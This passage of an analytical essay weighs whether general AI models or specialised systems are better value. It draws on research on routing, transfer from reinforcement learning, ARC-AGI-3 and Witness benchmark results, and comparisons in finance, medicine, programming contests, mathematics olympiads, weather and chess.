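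The NVIDIA researchers also concede that large models have a head start, because companies have already invested heavily in the infrastructure to serve them. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome. It sells chips for both large and small models, including chips for consumer devices, and the paper recommends several of its small models and software products. The researchers say the views are their own. It isn't obvious that NVIDIA would sell more chips if companies switched to small models, but it would benefit if more people used AI or ran it on their own machines.

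The case for specialised systems seems strongest for agents that do the same few things very many times. The estimate of 10 to 30 times is for the cost of running models of particular sizes, but a developer has to compare the prices suppliers charge. If a supplier already offers a cheap general model, the developer may get much of the saving without training anything.

### Choosing a model for each request

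An agent with several models must choose which one to use for each request, which developers call routing. One method is to try a cheap model first and pass the request to a large model only if the first answer looks doubtful. If the cheap model costs c per request, the large one costs g, and the system passes on a share p of requests, the average cost is c + p × g. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the large one, this saves money as long as the system passes on fewer than 80% of requests.

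It is hard to tell which of a small model's answers are likely to be wrong. Kaliaperumal tested a way to do this with a model of 1.5 billion weights on 100 school mathematics problems. The model tried each problem four times, and its most common answer was right on 62 of them. He then estimated how likely each answer was to be right, using signals such as how often the four attempts agreed. Of the 50 answers with the highest estimates, 47 were right. A system that kept those 50 answers and sent the other problems to a larger model would have halved its use of the larger model, but three of the answers it kept would have been wrong. He designed this test after seeing the model's results, so the method might do worse on new problems.

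Routing between strong general models seems to save less. Kaliaperumal also compared six such models on 14 benchmarks. The best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark, so a perfect router could add only 2.4 points. A router that chose the cheapest model within one point of the best cut costs by only 5%, even though it knew every model's scores beforehand.

### Programs, distilled models and helpers

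For some repeated work, the cheapest specialised system is an ordinary computer program. Platt and Nayak kept their ship records in a database, so a general model could answer the question about course changes by writing a database query instead of reading the 74,000 tokens of records. If it read 2,000 tokens of instructions and wrote a 500-token query, this would cost about half a cent at Luna's prices. Compared with that, the fine-tuned ship model would save only about a quarter of a cent per question and need roughly two years to repay $20,000. If users often ask the same kind of question, the harness can save the program and run it again for almost nothing.

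Having a general model write a program only works when someone can state the procedure exactly. A program can find ships that turned by more than 45 degrees, but it would struggle to recognise every way an angry customer might ask for a refund. Small language models are more useful for work like the refund requests, where the task stays the same but the wording varies. The general model's program might also contain a mistake and repeat it thousands of times, so it's worth testing before anyone relies on it.

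Distillation suits the same kind of work. As with the ship model, the developer pays for expensive general models only while preparing the training data, then runs the small model every day.

Small models can also help a general model produce its answers. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa distilled a small model for this job and estimate that it would make several large open models up to 6.6 times faster for a single user. They also trained small models to screen prompts for safety and to use tools. Their company is designing a chip for these models but hasn't built it, so the speed estimates come partly from simulation. The small model may draft most of the tokens, but the large model still determines the answer, so counting tokens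 would greatly overstate the specialised system's share of the work.

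## Whether training on some tasks improves performance on others

Suppose that teaching a model to use one office program costs $2 million, as in the earlier estimate. If none of that training helps with anything else, 10,000 such skills would cost $20 billion, and somebody would have to identify each one in advance. If a model trained on the first hundred could pick up the rest from a few examples, the cost would be about $200 million, and the model could also do work that nobody had thought to include. Strong transfer therefore favours general reasoning. With weak transfer, one model could still do many tasks, but only if its developers had paid to train it on each one.

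Pretraining clearly improves performance on other tasks, as BERT's results showed. The disagreement is mostly about whether later training does too, especially reinforcement learning, on which laboratories now spend heavily.

### Correlated test scores

If skills transfer, a model that is good at one task should usually be good at others. Test scores fit this prediction. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

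Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The data came from an index that combines 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The post doesn't give the number of models.

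The largest component accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. Every benchmark counted positively towards it, with fairly similar weights, so it appears to measure general capability. The next component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The author showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised them as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

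Other analyses have found different numbers of components. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three components (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

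Correlated scores don't prove that skills transfer. Suppose programming and legal drafting have nothing in common, and a laboratory has a separate team working on each. Its 2024 model scores 20% on programming and 30% on legal drafting, its 2025 model 50% and 55%, and its 2026 model 80% and 75%. The models rank in the same order on both tests, although neither team's work helped the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* similarly warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

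Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, and the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. It treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But this component is much smaller than the general one, and some unevenness would be unsurprising even if most skills transferred well. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark also follow general capability, which is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

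### Training only on mathematics

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on one subject themselves and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems in two ways. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Another was trained with supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

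| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

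Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other ability in the table, though instruction following barely changed. Training by imitation improved mathematics almost as much but made the model worse at most other things. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing models. Most models that had become good at mathematics didn't improve correspondingly in other areas, but the gains carried over better in those trained with reinforcement learning.

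The large improvement in planning probably has little to do with mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate short solutions without extended reasoning, improved only from 13% to 16% on the competition problems but from 10.7% to 69.3% on planning. It seems more likely that the original model could already do much of the planning but didn't answer in the way the test required.

The paper's main measure of transfer divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. The reported figure for reinforcement learning is about 80%, but it falls to about 15% if we exclude planning from the calculation. The gains of 15 percentage points in science and 11 in programming are substantial, but both subjects are close to mathematics, and the gain on medical questions was under three points.

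Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it changes the model less. The model practises on its own answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it imitates text that another model wrote. On mathematics, the model's internal representations changed less than half as much after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning. But on tests that need little reasoning, where fine-tuning harmed performance most, the changes were almost equal, so the explanation may be incomplete.

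### Fields that models have read less about

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. For each of six fields, they trained a separate copy of each model on 3,000 examples from that field, then tested it on tasks from all six.

Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on another field. They made meaningful progress in the other three fields (logic puzzles, predicting what code will output, and answering questions about tables) only when they trained on the field itself. The pattern was much the same for both sizes of model.

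Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining data, which contain a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Practice in one of these fields may help the model use knowledge it already has of another. The less familiar fields require new skills, which practice elsewhere didn't supply. If they are right, this is a serious problem for the general-reasoning view, which relies on transfer most for work with little training data. The problem might not rule out an AI chief executive, since people have written a lot about management, but little of that writing describes how a particular company works.

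The experiment used few examples and fairly small models, so transfer might be stronger at a larger scale. Cheng and colleagues' final models, trained on all the fields together, beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% across 17 tasks. A developer who could obtain data for every field would get a broadly capable model whether or not training on one field improved performance on others.

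*Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports more encouraging results from puzzles. Training on logic improved scores by 13.3% on a category called cognition and by 9.1% on problems about graphs (networks of connected points). Training on games improved algebra scores by 21.8%, but the model did poorly at the games themselves, so the gain is hard to explain as a transfer of skill at games. The researchers suggest that the model learned to handle constraints. The reward also included a small bonus for the right format, so the model may have learned something simpler, such as how to present an answer.

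### When practice makes a model worse elsewhere

Transfer can also be negative. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied agents that act over many steps. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and four environments:

- WebShop, where the agent finds and buys products online
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid
- ALFWorld, a simulated household
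- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory that requires similar actions to ALFWorld but longer experiments

In preliminary experiments, when the model was trained in only one of the four environments at a time, its success rose in that environment and fell in the other three.

How much the model lost depended on the environment it was trained in. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was better when that environment gave the agent more information to process and required more complex plans. Similarity between environments mattered less. Sokoban prepared the model for the simulated laboratory better than the household did, although the household looks much more like a laboratory. Four environments are too few to establish this by correlation alone, but Liu and colleagues also added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw during training, and its performance elsewhere consistently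 improved.

Letting the model reason step by step also helped it retain its other abilities. When it was shown examples before reinforcement learning, the skills they covered survived later training on something else, but other skills deteriorated. Without expert demonstrations, its success rate in the laboratory stayed close to zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, and some practice at shopping didn't help.

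These results suggest that a laboratory can't assume that training its model in one more environment will make the model more general. The laboratory may first have to prevent the new training from damaging what the model can already do. However, Liu and colleagues trained a small model in one environment at a time, and mixing many environments could reduce the damage.

### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

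Another approach is to test already trained models on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles in Chollet's earlier tests with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that every leading model initially scored below 1%, including GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

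The scoring makes these numbers look worse than a simple count of solved levels would. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, adopted the same measure for their own puzzles. For each solved level, leaving aside a cap, the score is

(human's number of actions ÷ model's number of actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person to solve a level scores 25% on it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unsolved level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

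Still, the early models struggled. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, examined 160 of their attempts in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Opus 4.7 soon found that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 concluded that a game about key combinations might be Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game, and wasted actions as a result. This is a kind of harmful transfer, since experience with other games led it to the wrong theory.

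Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which allows comparisons between companies' models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing long sessions.

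Astra's two scores probably differ largely because the model could keep more of what it had worked out earlier in one run than in the other. Extra training can't explain the gap, because the model was the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model retain its reasoning between moves, and the other turned on compaction, which shortens the record of a long session so that the model can continue. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

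Whether the higher score is fair depends on the purpose of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but not harnesses built for the benchmark. That seems reasonable, because an employer would also use a model with its memory features turned on. Strands Agents, which makes general agent software, reports that even Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness. The company ran this test itself, so the result isn't directly comparable with ARC Prize's verified score.

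Astra's result is good evidence that a current model can learn the rules of a small game it hasn't seen and use them efficiently, but much weaker evidence that this ability came from training on unrelated work. After March, anyone could see what kind of games the test contained, and a laboratory could have built hundreds of similar ones for practice. The private games would still have new rules, but the format would be familiar. We also can't infer from the result whether notes that work for the length of a game would work for months in a job.

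### Did Opus 5's improvement carry over to Witness?

Witness is a useful check because its games are similar to those in ARC-AGI-3 but come from different developers. The player draws a path across a grid without knowing the rules, and learns from rejected attempts. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 had scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and that its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

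Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the same genre, although Witness couldn't identify which data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Kaliaperumal later called the episode the clearest example in 2026 of benchmark gains failing to transfer.

Ning and colleagues' September paper reports fuller results from 17 private games, each with 20 levels. Every model played with the same harness, which describes the board in text and doesn't let the model run code. The first five levels of each game introduce the rules, and later levels mainly test whether the model can apply them on larger boards.

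| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Results on the first five levels support the claim fairly well. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but only a third higher on Witness. Astra doubled Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score without scoring higher on Witness. But over all 20 levels, Opus 5 scored nearly three times as high as Sol and more than five times as high as Opus 4.8, which got 1.8. A large part of the improvement therefore carried over, but it helped more with applying rules over a long game than with discovering them.

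The harness also obscures some of Opus 5's improvement. When the researchers replaced the text description with a raw grid of pixel values, Opus 4.8's score on the first five levels fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5's stayed at about 30. With a minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 5 scored 11.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 3.3. Under those conditions, Opus 5's advantage looks much more like the jump on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic could have produced that advantage by training on similar grids, or it could be a side effect of better general reasoning, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

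Discovering the rules is still the main difficulty for the best models. On eight public games, Opus 5 scored 60 without help, 64 with general advice and 98 when the researchers told it the rules. Astra's scores were almost the same.

A harness that allowed code raised Opus 5's score on the private games to 68. The score fell to 4 when the researchers counted only the levels where the model had worked out the winning moves without code. In many cases the model had written a program to search for a path. This is a legitimate way to solve puzzles, but it makes the score harder to interpret as evidence of how well the model infers rules.

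### Practising on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues also tested whether practice at discovering rules transfers. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 22 games and then tested it on the 17 private ones, whose rules didn't appear in training. Its score on the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. The same training didn't improve the results of a model with 9 billion weights.

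They then gave the larger model four outside tests of inferring rules and checking hypotheses, and its average score rose by 4.1 percentage points. It improved from 73.8% to 78.6% at decoding invented ciphers and from 86.3% to 88.6% at choosing experiments that eliminate wrong hypotheses. It also did better at discovering physical laws and at looking for evidence against its own hypotheses, but these two gains were less statistically certain.

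The training transferred to new rules and new kinds of problem, although the effect was small and all four tests involve reasoning similar to the puzzles. Ning works at Fleet AI, which made the training games and has some interest in finding that such training is broadly useful.

The study also tested the model on the eight public games with and without the rules. Before training, the model scored 8 without the rules and 10 with them. After some training, it scored 16 without them and 48 with them. This suggests that the training improved the model's use of rules much more than its ability to discover them. That could still be valuable in jobs with written procedures, which are common, but it wouldn't be enough in jobs that have none.

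### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most informative experiment would test whether models trained in more environments need fewer examples to learn a new task, as one of Patel's readers proposed. Liu and colleagues trained in one environment at a time, and Ning and colleagues used one fixed set of games. Cheng and colleagues compared training on single fields with training on a mixture, but the mixture included every field they tested, so none of the fields was new to the model trained on it.

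A better version could go as follows:

1. Take identical copies of one pretrained model and train them in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total amount of practice.
2. Teach every copy the answer formats, so that learning how to respond doesn't look like transfer.
3. Write new tasks after the training has finished, some close to the training environments and some from quite different fields, such as sorting laboratory slides or planning a company's budget.
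4. Measure how many examples or corrections each copy needs to reach a competent person's accuracy, and check whether it has become worse at anything else.

If general reasoning is developing in the way Ngo expects, the number of examples a model needs to learn a new task should keep falling as training environments are added, even in fields far from the training. If models mostly collect separate skills, that number should fall only for tasks close to the training.

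The rate of decline would matter as much as the direction. Suppose a model needs n₁ examples after training in one environment, and

n = n₁ × E⁻ᵇ

after training in E environments. If b is zero, the additional environments don't help at all. If b is 0.3, ten times as many environments halve the number of examples. With b at 1, cutting the biologist's labelling from 2,000 dots to 20 would take 100 times as many environments, which a large laboratory could perhaps afford. With b at 0.3, it would take about 4.6 million times as many, and the laboratory would do better to train the most valuable skills directly.

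## How specialised and general systems have compared on the same tasks

An employer may not care whether a general model acquired a skill through reasoning or through practice in many environments, as long as it does the work better than a specialised system would. Researchers in several fields have tested both kinds of system on the same tasks. The models tested before 2025 are now obsolete, but their results include some of the clearest cases of general models catching up with specialised ones.

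### Finance

In March 2023, the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news, company filings and transcripts of earnings calls, as well as on general text. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 and with small models fine-tuned for a single task.

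Most of their scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The last row of the table gives accuracy instead. All scores are percentages.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
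| Classifying headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Relations between named entities | no result | 47 | 56 |
| Multi-step questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks both were tested on. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so this doesn't show that financial training was useless. The BloombergGPT scores also come from Bloomberg's own paper.

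The small models did much better than BloombergGPT, and they clearly beat GPT-4 on half the tasks. But they were very narrow. The system that scored 83 at finding names had trained on similar agreements. The same kind of system scored 17 when trained on general text, worse than GPT-4 given no examples. *InvestPhilBench* similarly concludes from later work that financial training helps a lot with classification and sentiment but doesn't close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning.

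More recent financial models haven't clearly done better. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open models text from 45,964 quarterly reports and had them predict which companies' shares would do best relative to the market. As a group, the five financial models had a small advantage on the day the market could first react, but no reliable advantage the next day. General Qwen models did best individually. Size may partly explain those results, since the largest general model had 32 billion weights and the largest financial one had 14 billion. None of the 13 was a frontier model, and they weren't much use for picking shares. In one of its better settings, Qwen3-32B's ranking had a correlation of only 0.076 with the actual returns.

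Specialising in a field can also fail to help with a new task in that field. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, such as a growth rate that contradicts a table. They tested two financial models built from the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model had an F1 score of 9.9, and the financial versions scored 15.8 and 3.2. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0.

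Moving to a newer general model therefore gained 30 points, while financial training gained six in one case and lost almost seven in the other. Training on the error-finding task itself did work, and improved the score of the larger Qwen3-14B by 10.7%. (GPT-4o scored highest, at 48.3, but He and colleagues had also used it to write the errors. People scored 63.6.)

Companies that build specialised financial models report that their models outperform general ones. For example, *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its family of models outperformed the general model Qwen3 on three financial benchmarks. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and Qwen3 is no longer a current model.

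### Medicine

The best-known early comparison in medicine involved Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in the prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

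1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set. The software discards the questions that it gets wrong.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

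In a simpler set-up, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with explanations it had written itself and 83.8% with ones that medical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt also improved GPT-4's results on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing by about as much as in medicine. However, it relies on training questions from the same exam, so it doesn't show how a general model performs without preparation. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. They found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the test questions, but couldn't rule it out.

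By 2025, doctors were using specialised products such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites medical sources. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 benchmark items. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all general models, did better than both. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* used newer general models, which also did better than the clinical tools.

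This result attracted a lot of criticism. One peer reviewer of the journal version, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, wrote that the first draft had fundamental design flaws, although its basic observation might be right. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* points out that general models train on public data that include medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the benchmarks.

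A larger study found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues used 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. They showed 149 doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without saying which system had written which. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also did best on the other four criteria, which included usefulness and the quality of its sources.

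OpenEvidence supplied these questions and ran the survey, but an independent statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. GPT-5.5 may also have scored badly partly because its answers were usually shorter, and the doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But OpenEvidence was also ahead on accuracy on questions from HealthBench, where its score was +14.1, so a favourable choice of questions can't explain all of its advantage.

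Feng and colleagues contrast their study with one that favoured general models. That study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system, and its 12 graders all worked at one institution. Doctors may ask the two kinds of product different things, and each product may be better at what its own users ask. It's also unclear how specialised OpenEvidence's underlying models are. Like OpenAI's legal assistant, a clinical product can get much of its advantage from its search index and instructions. Feng and colleagues see their result as evidence for careful engineering rather than against general models.

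### Programming contests

OpenAI compared a specialised system with a more general successor in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1 and gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems. It then added a strategy that engineers had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The IOI awards points for solving parts of a problem, called subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. The specialised system, o1-ioi, worked in this way:

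1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It generated test inputs and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
3. It scored each group, using a learned estimate of quality and the results of the tests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored about 156, so the selection strategy added almost 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next model, o3, without dividing them into subtasks. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the software submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The model scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

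On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, the original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, and the hand-designed strategy raised it to 2214. The next model, o3, reached 2724 without that strategy, which was almost twice the gain over o1 that all the specialisation had produced. o3 had learned some of the same techniques during training. For difficult problems, it often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

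This is close to what one would predict from Sutton's essay. It's weaker evidence for general reasoning, because OpenAI trained o3 with a lot more reinforcement learning, and programming is one of the easiest subjects for that kind of training. OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself, after the contest, though it checked that the problems weren't in the training data.

Hand-designed strategies still help when a model isn't strong enough alone. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system of sampling, grouping and ranking, built around gpt-oss-120b, an open general model. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems.

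OpenAI seems to have stopped developing a separate line of coding models. It released the original Codex, a language model for code, in 2021 and further Codex models until early 2026. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that its main model, GPT-5.4, included the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. Kaliaperumal reports that by July the general model GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Codex is now the name of a product that runs on OpenAI's main models.

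### The mathematical olympiad

General models also overtook specialised ones on the International Mathematical Olympiad, although the grading has varied.

| Contest | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using the olympiad's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The olympiad's official coordinators |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
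| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Anthropic, after the contest |

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and one problem took the system three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, the two general models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit.

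The 2025 Gemini result is the most reliable of the general models' scores, because the olympiad's graders confirmed it. The perfect score in 2026 is a company claim. The problems also change every year, so the rise from 28 to 42 doesn't measure progress precisely. AlphaProof's approach still has one advantage for work where mistakes have serious consequences: software checks its proofs, so nobody has to rely on a human grader to find a gap.

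### Where specialised systems still lead

There is little evidence that general language models have been used to predict protein structures directly. AlphaFold 2, whose breakthrough came in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures. A general model can describe what a protein does, but it would normally call a system like AlphaFold to predict the positions of the protein's atoms.

In weather forecasting, the main competition has been between specialised AI and conventional physics simulations. A general model asked about the weather will look up a forecast. Google DeepMind's specialised system, GraphCast, learned from 39 years of global weather records. In 2023 it beat the leading European forecasting model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European weather centre has run its own AI system alongside its conventional one since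 2025.

General models can play chess, but badly compared with engines. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated its rating at about 1200. The best engines have ratings around 3600. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is D points weaker can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. With a difference of 2,400 points, that is about one point in a million games. Current general models are probably stronger than o3 was, but they would have to improve enormously to compete without calling an engine.

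The evidence on medical images is closer to a direct comparison. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* presents MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general Gemma 3 models. MedGemma beat much larger general models on some image tasks and cost far less to run. Google ran the test itself, but it did at least check what the model had lost by specialising, and found only a small loss of Gemma's general ability.

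Small specialised models also remain useful for simple decisions that a business makes constantly, such as how to sort patients' messages to an online hospital or requests to customer service. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared a classifier with 100 million weights, fine-tuned on one hospital's messages, with the general model Qwen2.5-7B and a medical language model. The classifier was best at identifying what kind of request a patient was making. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because only the classifier had seen the hospital's data. A current general model might do as well if its prompt included the hospital's rules and a few examples.

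Code completion is similar because the system has to suggest the next few words before the programmer types them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that its specialised completion model handled more than 400 million requests a day. This is evidence that such models are heavily used, but not that they make better suggestions than a general model would with more time.

### What separates the two groups

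General models have mostly caught up in fields where both the question and the answer are text. Finance, medicine and programming all have huge written literatures, and a model can use what it learned from other text to interpret an unfamiliar question. Weather records and atomic coordinates also contain a lot of information, but little of it is language. Medical images are in between, because general models now accept images but have been trained on far fewer tissue slides than ordinary photographs.

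Plentiful data or a good simulation helps specialised systems, but general models can use them too. Programming contests have automatic tests, which are also used to train general models. Chess has a perfect simulation and millions of recorded games, many of them in text. Specialised systems do best when the task also benefits from a kind of computation that language models do slowly. For example, a chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a general model takes to write a paragraph about one.

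Speed matters most when an answer is useful only for a moment. Writing 1,000 programs for one contest problem is reasonable when a contestant has hours, but not when a programmer is waiting for a tool to complete a line of code. A doctor may be willing to wait half a minute for a better answer to a medical question. So a general model could replace a specialised system for difficult questions but be too slow to be useful for very frequent ones in the same field.

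The hospital messages are in ordinary language, but the correct category depends on how one hospital organises its work, which a model can't learn from public text. Patel's biologist uses the same kind of local knowledge. A specialised system has an advantage here only if someone has collected enough examples to train it, and a general model may need just a page of instructions if someone can write the rules down.

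### Did the general models practise for the test?

Comparisons can be biased in favour of general models if their developers trained them for the contest in question. Google trained the version of Gemini that took the 2025 olympiad with extra reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on how to approach olympiad problems. The model still differed greatly from AlphaProof because it could do many other things, but this preparation makes its result weaker evidence of how a general model handles mathematics that nobody prepared it for.

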